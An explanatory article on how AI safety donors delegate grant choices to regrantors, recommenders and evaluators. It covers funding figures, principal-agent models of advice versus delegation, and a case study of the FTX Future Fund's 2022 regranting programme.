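# Regranting and distributed recommenders in AI safety philanthropy

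## How donors delegate the choice of AI safety grants

AI safety is research, policy work and public advocacy that aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or loss of human control. Philanthropy funds much of the work outside the AI companies, and a small number of wealthy donors supply most of that money. The largest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, leave most of the choice of grants to the professional staff of Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy.

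Some donors give budgets, or a say over budgets, to *delegates* outside their own staff. These are researchers, founders and writers who keep their day jobs and look for things to fund on the side. A *regrantor* is a delegate with a personal budget who can start a grant alone, subject to a legal and risk check. A *recommender* (or evaluator) has no budget but estimates how much value each applicant would create at each level of funding, and a formula converts several recommenders' estimates into grant amounts.

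### What the grants pay for

Regrants mostly pay for people's time, followed by computing power, travel and events. The amounts vary widely. Manifund, an open platform that started in 2023, publishes a ledger of its regrantors' gifts, *Where regrantors give*. It lists $500 for emergency travel to a conference, $900 for a student to present his work at NeurIPS (a large machine-learning conference), and $32,000 for three months of one person's move into safety research and software engineering.

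Organisations need larger grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gets most of its money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* includes $289,000 for MATS, which trains new researchers, $548,000 for METR, which measures what AI models can do, $783,000 for a centre that supports journalism about AI, and a little over $2 million for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. Coefficient Giving made a much larger grant of $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. It is the largest AI safety grant the foundation has made, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

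### Why choosing is hard

Suppose a donor had made all of these grants. How would they find out which ones were a good idea?

Donors who want to judge grants by their results would have to wait, because philanthropy can back work that takes decades to show them. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* counts this long horizon among philanthropy's advantages, but acknowledges that policy advocacy and scientific research are inherently hard to test in any way that predicts success. AI safety grants have no equivalent of a share price, so people judge them by proxies, which can mislead.

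The grant Manifund cites most proudly was made in August 2023, when four of its regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group that merged into Resolution three years later. Manifund calculated that, as an investment, the grant would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the whole regranting programme had cost until then. This is good evidence that the regrantors spotted a team early. But the calculation values Timaeus by what a later funder paid, so it doesn't measure whether the research makes any AI system safer. Manifund also published it in an appeal for donations, where one would expect to see the best case.

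Grant results are also skewed. Coefficient Giving's standard illustration compares two $1 million grants. One will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Since 0.1 × 5,000 = 500, a donor who cares only about expected value should be indifferent between them. If the second grant could prevent 10,000 deaths instead, the donor should take the gamble, and keep taking similar ones even though nine in ten fail. A portfolio built this way will get most of its value from very few grants. Coefficient Giving says it expects roughly that pattern, with some grants having no effect, many performing about as planned, and a few doing a disproportionate share of the good.

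No one can be very sure that a few AI safety grants matter far more than the rest. The case for this rests on an analogy with venture capital and on famous examples such as the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, and Open Philanthropy admitted in its original 2016 essay on the subject that the examples might suffer from survivorship bias. Still, the assumption is reasonable, and most arguments for delegation depend on it. If it holds, missing one of the most important grants is worse than funding several that fail, and a process that requires many people to agree will tend to miss the ones that look odd.

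Applicants also make grants harder to evaluate because they have an incentive to oversell. Oliver Habryka, who launched the funding platform Lightcone Commons in July 2026, says that evaluation is often adversarial, that the relevant facts are scattered across the internet, and that many of the best grants are too small to justify a long investigation. Funders may also have many applications to review. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 in the first round of its Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

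### Who can choose

Donors can choose grants themselves, but the time this takes is the main reason for busy donors to delegate. Habryka advises funders who want to choose projects directly on Lightcone Commons to set aside about 50 hours per round. Working out which evaluators to trust takes about 10 hours, and a funder who already trusts an evaluator can finish in two or three.

Donors usually delegate the choice of grants to foundation staff. Staff are less slow than they were, though regranting programmes have long used their reputation for slowness as a selling point. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator, and the foundation approved $10 million for a mathematician's new institute 12 days after the first conversation. Manifund says it can get money into a grantee's bank account within a week of a regrantor's recommendation.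 That is faster, but for most projects the difference between one week and two is not decisive.

A donor can delegate to a committee whose members share the work, as the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund did for years, or to regrantors who decide independently. In 2025 Manifund offered each of its regrantors at least $100,000 to give away, on the theory that sole responsibility encourages more speculative grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund falls between these two models. Its twelve recommenders in 2025 could each back projects that the others rated at zero, and Tallinn decided how far to defer to each of them. Donors can also let a crowd decide through quadratic funding, in which the gifts of many small donors determine how a large donor's matching money is divided, and the number of givers counts for more than the size of any one gift.

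A donor can use more than one of these. Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving, also gave $29 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026 and pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons.

Funders disagree about what most limits AI safety grantmaking, and this affects how useful delegation is. Coefficient Giving says its impact is limited mainly by staff time, and it is hiring aggressively. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing head of the Long-Term Future Fund doubts that evaluation time is the largest bottleneck. The outgoing head argues that the field lacks people who notice important things that everyone else underrates, and that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop this ability because it leaves little time for building organisations or doing technical work. The same post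 acknowledges that full-time staff are better at getting through large numbers of small applications. If Coefficient Giving is right, part-time delegates are useful mainly because they add evaluation time, but on the other view they may notice things that additional staff would miss, however many were hired.

Manifund's argument is more modest than either, and perhaps easier to defend. It holds that many people will spend their first $100,000 of grants better than a professional spends their last $100,000. A regrantor can do this by knowing of two or three good opportunities that a programme officer has never heard of, even if the regrantor is no better a judge of grants.

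### Choosing the worker and choosing the picker

The common advice in this field to "fund people, not projects" causes some confusion because a delegated grant involves two people, the one who does the work and the one who chooses whom to fund.

In announcing its 2025 programme, Manifund wrote that the most important choice it and its donors face is who gets the budgets. It also advised regrantors to back people over projects, as investors in young companies back founders over ideas. The first is about choosing who picks the grants and the second is about choosing who does the work, so a donor could accept either one and reject the other. A foundation could give a scientist ten years of unrestricted money without using a delegate, and a regrantor could require a line-by-line project plan before making a grant. Evidence that scientists do better work with long, flexible funding, however strong,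 is therefore not evidence for giving budgets to regrantors.

Doing research and choosing grants also call for different skills. Manifund wants its regrantors to have good taste, five or more hours a month to spare, contacts in places that other funders don't reach, and preferably no existing job as a grantmaker. A brilliant researcher may lack the time or the contacts. In practice, the roles overlap. Several of the 2025 regrantors first came to Manifund as grantees, and Manifund compares a regranting budget to a reward for good past work. This approach assumes that people who do good research will also recognise it in others, which may well be true but needs its own evidence.

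People who choose grants are also much harder to assess than people who carry out the work. Manifund's 22 regrantors had made 331 grants by July 2026, or about 15 each. Suppose that one in twenty grants by an ordinary regrantor is a large success. The chance that such a regrantor has no success in 15 grants is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46%. A regrantor who is twice as good, with one success in ten, would still have none about 21% of the time. Even after waiting years for these results, a donor who drops every regrantor without a success would lose about a fifth of the better ones.

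Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) gives a sense of how little the evaluators who choose grants are checked. The charity, which advises donors, studies evaluators, passes the fund's donations to the ones it trusts, and leaves the choice of grants to them. In 2026 it approached eight possible evaluators of work on global catastrophic risks. Only one was available and ready for assessment, and it specialises in nuclear weapons.

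### How much money passes through delegates

Regranting and distributed recommenders account for a small share of AI safety philanthropy, according to figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Many of these figures are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Who chooses | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Foundation staff | $409M | 232 | $1B |
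| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Recommenders and a formula | $35M | 88 | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Evaluators whom funders opt to follow | $0 | 0 | $45M |
| Manifund | Regrantors and other donors on the platform | $6M | 144 | $8M |
| All 13 funders in the bulletin's table | | $566M | | $1.85B |

The three delegate programmes total $41 million in 2025, about 7% of all funding counted, and $117 million in 2026, about 6%. The amount nearly triples, but the share falls slightly because some other funders are growing faster. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing in 2025 but may give $250 million in 2026, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, may grow from $60 million to $200 million. Some money is counted twice in the totals, since one fund may give through another. The delegates' share is slightly lower than these figures imply, because Manifund's total includes gifts from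 ordinary donors, and its regrantors gave only about $2 million in the 2025 cycle.

Delegates account for a much larger share of grants than of dollars. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund together backed 232 projects in 2025, and Coefficient Giving made the same number of grants. The average was about $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving, $390,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and roughly $14,000 for a single regrant on Manifund. Someone who wants six months' salary to try out an idea is much more likely to deal with a delegate than one would expect from the dollar totals.

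The Long-Term Future Fund, a familiar source of grants for individuals, closed in August 2026. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants, many of them to individuals, worth just under $35 million in total. Its managers spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations. EA Funds, its parent, said that other funders had moved into the same area, that the managers had more valuable things to do, and that the grants they were most excited about (to individuals, to companies and for work close to politics) created legal trouble for the charity that housed the fund. Of the roughly $3.7 million that remained, about $2.8 million was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, where some of the old managers are now evaluators. The other $0.9 million is initial funding for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head.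 EA Funds chose a new name because it attributed the old fund's record mostly to the judgement of particular people, and Giving What We Can declined to carry over its favourable assessment for much the same reason.

### What a donor would want to know

For a donor considering delegation, it matters whether delegates find more successes than staff or a committee would, whether they fund more varied work, and whether they fund their friends.

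The usual measure for the first is the *hit rate*, the share of grants that turn out to be large successes by a stated criterion. A funder with 60 grants, three of which grow into leading organisations, has a hit rate of 5%. The rate depends heavily on the criterion, since the same 60 grants would score far higher if publishing a paper counted as a success. A hit rate also leaves out how big each hit is, which is a problem in a field where people expect one hit to outweigh all the others.

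*Diversity* of grants is how much the projects differ from one another and from what other funders already support. Thirty grants for similar research in Berkeley would have little diversity. Manifund's regrantors have funded a research group in Sydney, a feature film about humanity's gradual loss of influence, and an exchange on AI governance with a focus on China. These projects are much more varied, though variety alone does not make any of them a good grant.

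*Capture* by a social network happens when delegates choose grantees by acquaintance instead of merit, as when a regrantor funds a former housemate over a stronger applicant whom nobody in the circle has met. But delegates also rely on the people they know for information. Manifund tells its regrantors that good grants are often "local", meaning that they come from the regrantor's own network. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote Open Philanthropy's 2016 essay, admitted that the case for a grant was sometimes hard to separate from the relationships around it. He thought he would lose too much by asking his friends to stand aside, because they included some of the people whose judgement he valued most. A reader of the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement made a similar point about Lightcone Commons, that in so small a field many grantees will be friends and former colleagues of their funders.

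Regrantors risk *adverse selection*, the tendency of projects still looking for money to be the ones that other informed funders have refused. A regrantor who finds a seemingly neglected project may not know that two foundations looked at it and learned that its leader had nothing to show for an earlier grant. Some regrantors consider this risk. When Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave $60,000 to a fellowship for bloggers who write about AI, he noted that existing funders had overlooked it and that he saw no adverse selection. But a refusal is often weak evidence against a project. Astral Codex Ten's grants programme, which covers much more than AI, turned down 612 of 654 applicants in 2025. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) lists among the reasons too little time to judge some ideas in depth, complicated conflicts of interest, and not enough money.

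## When a donor gains by giving up control

Donors delegate because someone else knows more than they do, but that person also has their own preferences. A regrantor who studies the inner workings of AI models will know which teams in that field are good, and may also want to give the field more money than the donor would. Economists call this the *principal-agent problem*: the principal (here the donor) relies on a better-informed agent (the delegate) who wants something slightly different.

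In the standard economic model, a donor often does better by handing the money over to a delegate than by asking for the delegate's advice and keeping the final decision. A cautious donor might keep the decision because that sounds safer.

### Advice and delegation in a simple model

The model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). Economists usually work with a simple version of it, which *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) sets out in full.

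Suppose a research group could use anything from nothing to $1 million. Let θ be the donor's ideal grant in millions of dollars, a number between 0 and 1. The delegate knows θ, but the donor knows only that every value is equally likely. The donor's loss is the squared distance between the actual grant and θ, so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The delegate's loss is the squared distance between the actual grant and θ + b, where b is the delegate's bias. If b = 0.1, the delegate always wants to give $100,000 more than the donor's ideal grant.

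A donor with no delegate should give $500,000, the middle of the range, for an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. A donor who delegates fully always gets a grant that is too high by b = 0.1, so the loss is b², or 0.010.

A donor who only takes advice can't rely on an exact figure from a delegate who prefers larger grants. Suppose the delegate wants to give $100,000 more than the donor would. If the donor believed the delegate's reports, a delegate who knew that the right grant for the donor was $500,000 would report $600,000. The donor would expect this and subtract $100,000, so the delegate would add another $100,000, and so on.

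A vague report can be credible. With b = 0.1, the delegate can credibly convey no more than whether the right grant is below or above $300,000. The donor gives $150,000 in the first case and $650,000 in the second, the midpoints of the two ranges. The line falls at $300,000 because a delegate who knows that this is exactly the right grant has nothing to gain by lying. This delegate would like to give $400,000, which is $250,000 away from both grants on offer. If the right grant is lower, the delegate prefers the smaller grant, and if it is higher, the larger. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, calculate the donor's loss when b = 0.1 as 37/1200, or about 0.031.

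So the losses are 0.083 without a delegate, 0.031 with advice and 0.010 with delegation, which correspond to typical (root-mean-square) errors of about $289,000, $176,000 and $100,000.

The donor corrects for bias in the advice, so grants based on it are the right size on average, but the donor gives the same $650,000 to a group that should get $350,000 and to one that should get $1 million. Under delegation, every grant is too large, but each one reflects what the delegate knows. The delegate prefers this arrangement too.

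Advice can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that each range must be 4b longer than the one below it, where b is the gap between their interests. With b = 0.1, only two ranges fit, with lengths 0.3 and 0.7. With b = 0.05, three fit. Once b reaches 0.25, only one fits, so the advice is worthless.

Cleverer ways of communicating help only a little. Blume and colleagues show that the donor does better if about one message in 126 gets garbled at random. Because a low report might then be a mistake, the donor gives slightly more after hearing one. That gives the delegate, who wants a larger grant, less reason to exaggerate. But the donor's loss falls only from 0.0308 to 0.0300.

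Delegation with a limit does much better. Goltsman and colleagues prove that the best possible rule in this model lets the delegate choose freely up to a ceiling of 1 − b, or $900,000 in the example. The table gives the donor's loss under each arrangement.

| Bias b | No delegate | Advice only | Full delegation | Delegation with the best ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0833 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
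| 0.10 | 0.0833 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 0.0833 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

The ceiling hardly matters when the delegate nearly agrees with the donor, but at b = 0.3 it determines whether delegation is worthwhile. This ceiling applies to each grant. A regrantor's budget limits only the total, which is weaker protection because the regrantor could still spend all of it on one favourite.

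Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, proved more generally that delegating beats asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. If a donor already knows that the right grant is between $400,000 and $600,000, giving $500,000 has a loss of 0.0033, a third of the loss from delegating to someone with a bias of 0.1. So a delegate who is worth having for a donor new to AI safety may not be worth having for one who has followed it for years.

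### Where the result fails

The donor in the model chooses an amount, but many small grants are yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to give an applicant the $40,000 they requested. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) studies decisions of this kind and finds that delegation has no advantage over advice.

Suppose 40% of applicants are good, and that funding a good one gains the donor as much as funding a bad one loses. The donor wants to fund anyone who is at least 50% likely to be good. The delegate gains 50% more than the donor from a good project, and so wants to fund anyone above 40%. The delegate can't exaggerate slightly, because the only possible answers are yes and no. If the delegate's evidence has the simple linear form that Garfagnini and colleagues often use, about two-thirds of the projects that get a yes are good. The donor should therefore approve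 all of them, which leads to the same grants as delegation. If the delegate's bias is very large, the donor should ignore the advice, and does better by keeping the decision than by delegating. A donor who has some independent evidence also does better by keeping the decision.

This weakens one common argument for regranting. When the request is for a fixed sum, a regrantor can convey what they know to the donor through a recommendation, so the case for giving the regrantor a budget has to rest on the time it saves.

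The model's donor also knows how biased the delegate is, whereas real donors have to guess. If the delegate's bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, the donor's average loss is 0.08, twice the loss when the bias is known to be 0.2 and nearly as much as with no delegate. Garfagnini and colleagues cite earlier work by Ottaviani in which advice is better than delegation once the delegate's bias is uncertain.

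Squared error also treats giving too much and giving too little as equally bad, which is wrong for a project that could do lasting damage, for example by publishing a dangerous method. Suppose that giving too much were 25 times as bad as giving too little by the same amount. A donor without a delegate would give a cautious $167,000 or so, with an expected loss of 0.23. Delegating fully to someone with a bias of 0.1 would raise the loss to 0.25. Most AI safety grants pay for salaries and computing, where the most likely bad outcome is waste, so this is a reason to check a minority of grants carefully but not much of a reason to avoid delegation.

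If a donor has several delegates and each can fund projects alone, a harmful project will be funded if any one of them approves it. With ten delegates who each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

A donor with several advisers can get honest advice by comparing their reports. Wolitzky describes a donor who follows two advisers when their reports agree and does something both would hate when they differ. Under the right conditions, both advisers then tell the exact truth. But this requires them to know the same facts, and regrantors are useful largely because they know different ones. A donor who punished disagreement would also miss projects that only one person appreciates.

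Wolitzky's lecture suggests that asking a biased adviser to compare options can be more informative than asking how good each one is. In an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take one, no matter which. The buyer has no reason to believe the seller's praise for both, but can believe the seller about which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a delegate who wants more money for a whole field may exaggerate how much it needs, but has less reason to lie about which of two projects in it is stronger.

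### Keeping a veto

The gain from delegation depends on the donor actually giving up control. A donor who sees a $600,000 grant from a delegate with a bias of 0.1 can work out that the right amount was $500,000, and will be tempted to cut it. A delegate who expects cuts will inflate the next proposal, and is then only advising the donor again. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

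Keeping a veto can sometimes help the donor. Garfagnini and colleagues mention a model by Marino in which the threat of a veto deters an agent from proposing low-quality projects, even when the agent's bias is small. They also cite Mylovanov, who showed that a veto can work well if the principal carefully chooses in advance what will happen after a refusal. But they find that an agent who knows the principal must also approve can be less cautious. The legal and risk checks in regranting programmes are narrower than these vetoes, as long as reviewers don't use them to reconsider whether a grant is a good idea.

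### Effort and pay

So far we have assumed that the delegate knows the right answer without effort. In practice, delegates have to read proposals and call references, which takes time they could spend on their own research.

Paying agents for results can backfire, as Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* gives the example of teachers, where critics of tying pay to test scores argue that teachers will drill the basic skills tested and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. (In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her students the answers.) Agents in the model care how much they work in total but not how they divide that work among tasks, so they move time towards whatever earns the most. The harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the incentives for the other parts should be. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage,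 even when the employer can measure some of the work well.

A donor can easily track how many grants a delegate makes, how much money they give, and how many days each decision takes, but will find it much harder to see whether the delegate looked for people nobody had heard of or turned down a plausible project for a good reason.

Paying delegates per grant is therefore a bad idea. Suppose a careful investigation takes ten hours and a quick look takes one. At $200 per grant, the careful delegate earns $20 an hour and the careless one earns $200.

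A percentage fee, such as the 2% for evaluators at Lightcone Commons, gives delegates no reason to split money into many small grants. But at 2%, a delegate would earn $20,000 from a $1 million grant and $400 from a $20,000 grant, though the smaller grant may take just as long to check. That makes the fee a poor fit for programmes meant partly to find small, obscure projects.

Some programmes pay their delegates. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange that has since collapsed, did so in 2022. Unpaid delegates still get something in return, such as influence and a reputation for spotting talent. Reputation has the same defect as test scores, because delegates earn it for successes that other people can see. They also lose much more of it for embarrassing failures than for missed opportunities, which is the wrong incentive if a few grants matter more than all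 the others. A delegate who cares about neither money nor reputation has no reason to rush, but also has no outside incentive to do the dull parts of the job.

A flat fee for time, regardless of how many grants result, is closest to what Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. They also recommend putting easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. A regranting programme can do this by having its staff handle contracts and payments, where speed is easy to reward, while regrantors find and judge potential grants.

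Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that employers should restrict outside work most when performance in the main job is hardest to measure, which seems to favour full-time foundation staff over part-time delegates. The best reply comes from the outgoing head of the Long-Term Future Fund, who argued that people develop good judgement by doing other work. Habryka said much the same in a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen of Manifund. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model doesn't include this benefit, which could easily outweigh the lost hours in a fast-moving technical field.

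### Why charity makes this harder

A business owner who can't watch a manager can offer a share of the profits. Nobody has to measure the manager's effort, because profit reflects every part of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that this fails when nobody can observe the principal's benefit well enough, and AI safety grants have no share price to serve as a proxy for that benefit.

A donor and a regrantor might disagree about whether a grant did good even if they both knew everything that resulted from it. Investors who disagreed about a company can at least agree on what its shares sold for, but grants have no equivalent price. Suppose a regrantor funds a campaign that delays a new AI model by a year. The regrantor may count this as one of the best grants of the decade, while the donor thinks it did harm.

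Without such a figure, donors rely on trust. Habryka told Chen that wealthy people tend to hire someone they know well, since even an adviser who diverted only 5% of a fortune would take many millions. He also expects philanthropic advisers to be tempted to recommend grants that sound good to a donor who thinks about them only briefly, and to hold back ones that seem weird, because a pleased donor will give them more money to direct. Habryka was planning a rival platform when he said this, and he acknowledged that these advisers probably give better advice than most alternatives. But even an honest adviser can give in to this temptation.

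He suggested two remedies. Advisers could publish their reasoning so that strangers can check it, as the charity evaluator GiveWell did in its early years. Donors could also see the proposed grants before committing any money. This is reassuring, but it also gives donors a kind of veto, so delegates have a reason to propose what the donors want to see.

### How delegates drift, and what donors can do

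| What the delegate does | Remedy | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Funds a pet cause more than the donor would | Choose like-minded delegates | They may know the same people as the donor and miss the same projects |
| Funds friends over stronger strangers | Require disclosure of personal ties | Delegates may avoid good applicants whom they know well |
| Prefers successes that people will notice | Review the grants later, including the reasoning behind them | Reviews are slow and take up experts' time |
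| Spends in a hurry before a deadline | Start with a small budget and let unspent money carry over | A good delegate can't back a large opportunity early on |
| Investigates too little | Ask for a written case and keep a veto | Decisions take longer, and the delegate may rely on the second check |

Spending deadlines encourage regrantors to make weaker grants. A regrantor who has $30,000 left in the last week of a programme, and will lose whatever they don't spend, only has to believe that a grant is better than nothing. If the money carried over, they would have to believe the grant was better than anything likely to turn up next year.

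Disclosure doesn't reduce a delegate's bias, but it helps the donor estimate it, and uncertainty about bias makes delegating much less beneficial. How often delegates favour their friends is an empirical question.

Charity has no profit figure, and the closest substitute is to review grants later. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses such reviews to raise or lower its speculators' budgets. However, reviewers have their own tastes, and a delegate whose next budget depends on their opinion will try to predict what they will like. This helps the donor only if the reviewers are good judges.

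Small first budgets limit the damage a bad regrantor can do, but the donor learns little about who is good at finding large successes, since even 15 grants are too few to judge that. The donor can still check for diligence by reading five write-ups to see whether the regrantor called anyone who might have advised against the grant.

Choosing like-minded delegates has the largest effect in the model. Halving the bias from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the loss from full delegation by three-quarters, from 0.040 to 0.010. But all of these figures assume that the delegate knows things the donor doesn't. A delegate who shares the donor's aims but reads the same blogs and goes to the same parties will mostly save the donor time. A better delegate shares the donor's aims but knows different people, though such delegates are harder to find and the donor will have less to go on when deciding whether to trust them.

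## The FTX Future Fund's regrantors, 2022

The largest trial of regranting in this field began in February 2022 and ended that November, when its only donor, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed. FTX's charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, paid for work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety, protection against pandemics and better forecasting. The fund aimed to spend up to $1 billion in 2022, according to *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023). It was run by a handful of staff with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. They could not find and check enough grants on their own to spend that much.

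### How the programme worked

*The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (Aschenbrenner and Beckstead, 2022) announced a first cohort of 21 regrantors in February. Most had budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars, to spend within about six months. In early April the fund expanded to more than 100 regrantors, some with as little as $100,000, according to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022). It also signed up more than 50 recommenders, who had no budgets but could propose grants on a short form and expect some deference. Unlike the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders, they did not rate a shared list of applicants. The fund set aside more than $100 million for the trial, which was to run until about October.

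Anyone could apply to be a regrantor by filling in a form and proposing at least one grant. The staff wanted people with ideas the staff would otherwise miss, and tended to prefer those without easy access to money. They also assigned places partly at random, to make the process fairer and selection less of a judgment on anyone's standing.

Regrantors found the grantee, handled all the discussions and were responsible for the quality of the grant. Staff then checked the proposal for possible harm, conflicts of interest and fit with the fund's tax-exempt status, and usually replied within 72 hours. Regrantors could fund people they knew if they disclosed any conflict. Staff were less willing to approve organisations that effective altruist donors already supported, because they mainly wanted to fund new things.

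Fast approval sometimes mattered. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity. Leach also had an offer from a law firm that would not wait long for an answer. The fund approved his $175,000 grant within 24 hours, and he accepted the grant.

The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants. Part of the pay depended on whether the fund itself later backed the projects they had started, and active regrantors could get larger budgets. Paying for volume rewards haste, for the reasons Holmstrom and Milgrom gave. The bonus for later funding discourages haste, since a careless grant is unlikely to attract a second one, but it also rewards regrantors for guessing what the staff will like. The fund's announcements gave no rates, so it is hard to say how strong either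 incentive was.

Regrantors never held the money, and the staff could refuse any grant. In practice, the staff presumed that a regrantor's proposal was good unless the checks turned up a problem. They approved recommenders' proposals less readily. One recommender later said that the staff had approved 11 of 21 proposals, worth about a third of the money requested.

### The first 262 grants

By June the fund had made 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million. Regrantors made most of them, but those chosen by staff accounted for over half the money. The remaining grants and investments came from an open call for applications.

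| | Regranting | Open call | Staff-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and investments | 168 | 69 | 25 |
| Total | $31M | $26M | $73M |
| Average | $185,000 | $380,000 | $2.9M |
| Under $50,000 | 110 | 6 | 3 |
| $50,000 to $500,000 | 47 | 49 | 6 |
| $500,000 or more | 11 | 14 | 16 |
| AI grants | 60 ($11M) | 15 ($5M) | 1 ($5M) |

Nearly two-thirds of the regrants were under $50,000, and these averaged about $18,000. More than 20 went to university students for summer research and study, mostly in AI safety. But 11 large regrants made up about three-quarters of the money. The largest was $5 million to Ought, a research organisation, for its AI research assistant Elicit.

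Regrantors mattered more for AI than for most of the fund's other causes. They made 60 of its 76 AI grants and supplied more than half of its AI money, while the staff made only one themselves. In biosecurity, regrantors supplied about $1 million of the $30 million.

More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more. Together, the regrantors had used less than a third of the money set aside. They would lose any money they had not spent by the end of the trial, but this had not yet caused a rush to spend it.

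### What the staff concluded

Regranting was the model that most excited the staff. They would not otherwise have known about most of the projects, which seemed about as good as the ones they funded in other ways. Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, and less than a quarter as much per grant, since the average regrant was about half the size of the average open-call grant.

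These figures leave out the regrantors' hours. But an open call takes up a lot of applicants' time, as Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out in the discussion of the update. If each of the roughly 1,600 unsuccessful applications took ten hours, together they took about 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work.

The staff also estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without deferring much to the regrantor. This suggests that regrantors helped mainly by finding projects, and much less by judging them differently from the staff. A recommender without a budget could have done much of the same work by suggesting projects to the staff. The regrantors' own judgement decided the other 20%, about $6 million. Those grants would be the most useful to follow up, but the staff didn't identify them.

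The open call disappointed the staff. It drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund accepted 4% of them. First reviewers gave a fifth of the applications at least six out of ten, and the fund backed 18% of that group, or about 60 of the 69 grants. The staff spent a lot of time debating borderline cases. They had hoped to attract technology founders from outside the field, but most of the interesting applications came from people already in it. One commenter objected that three weeks is too short for an outsider with a full-time job to develop a good proposal. That seems right, so the open call is weak evidence that such founders are hard to find.

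The staff-led grants went much as expected. They included $15 million for Longview Philanthropy and about $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups. The staff thought these grants were pretty good, but they also thought other funders would have paid for most of the best ones anyway.

The staff were assessing their own programme less than three months after expanding it. They were well placed to know whether they had already heard of a project, so their claim that regrantors found new ones deserves a fair amount of weight. They had much less evidence about the grants' quality, and they acknowledged that it was too early to tell how the new projects would turn out.

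### Objections at the time

The fund did not publish the names of its regrantors. When a commenter asked for a directory, another commenter, Jeff Kaufman, guessed that people seeking grants would overwhelm anyone on it. Ryan Carey thought a public list would make the system easy to game and leave it exposed to a single regrantor funding something harmful. With a list, an applicant could take the same project to one regrantor after another until one agreed.

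This is a case of the *unilateralist's curse*, in which the most optimistic person in a group decides the outcome because any member can act alone. Stefan Schubert had raised it in April, in reply to *Issues with centralised grantmaking* (MathiasKB, 2022), an essay that praised the programme. Michael Plant answered that a central funder makes the opposite mistake of refusing good projects, and that it isn't obvious which mistake is larger.

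The fund relied on its central check to catch harmful grants. If ten regrantors together have a 40% chance of approving a harmful project, and staff catch four in five of these, the chance that the project gets money falls to about 8%. Staff also saw every proposal, so they could notice when a project they had refused came back through another regrantor. They reported that the check had stopped a few bad grants and may also have stopped good ones whose risks they were unsure about.

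Secrecy was harder on people outside the regrantors' circles. A commenter called Gavin noted that the open call had let people without connections apply. By July the fund had no plans for another open call in the next few months and had discontinued the public form for recommending grants, so people who knew no regrantors had no obvious way to apply. Gavin suggested that regrantors could post anonymous descriptions of what they were looking for, with a form attached. This would have fixed much of the problem with little effort.

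Some of the grants were secret too. Peter Wildeford, who also worked in effective altruism, pointed out in May that people could hardly criticise grants they didn't know about, and Bankman-Fried agreed. The fund published many of its grants in June, but not all. Deogin (2022), in *Some important questions for the EA Leadership*, complained that the fund had refused to list a grant for the author's research.

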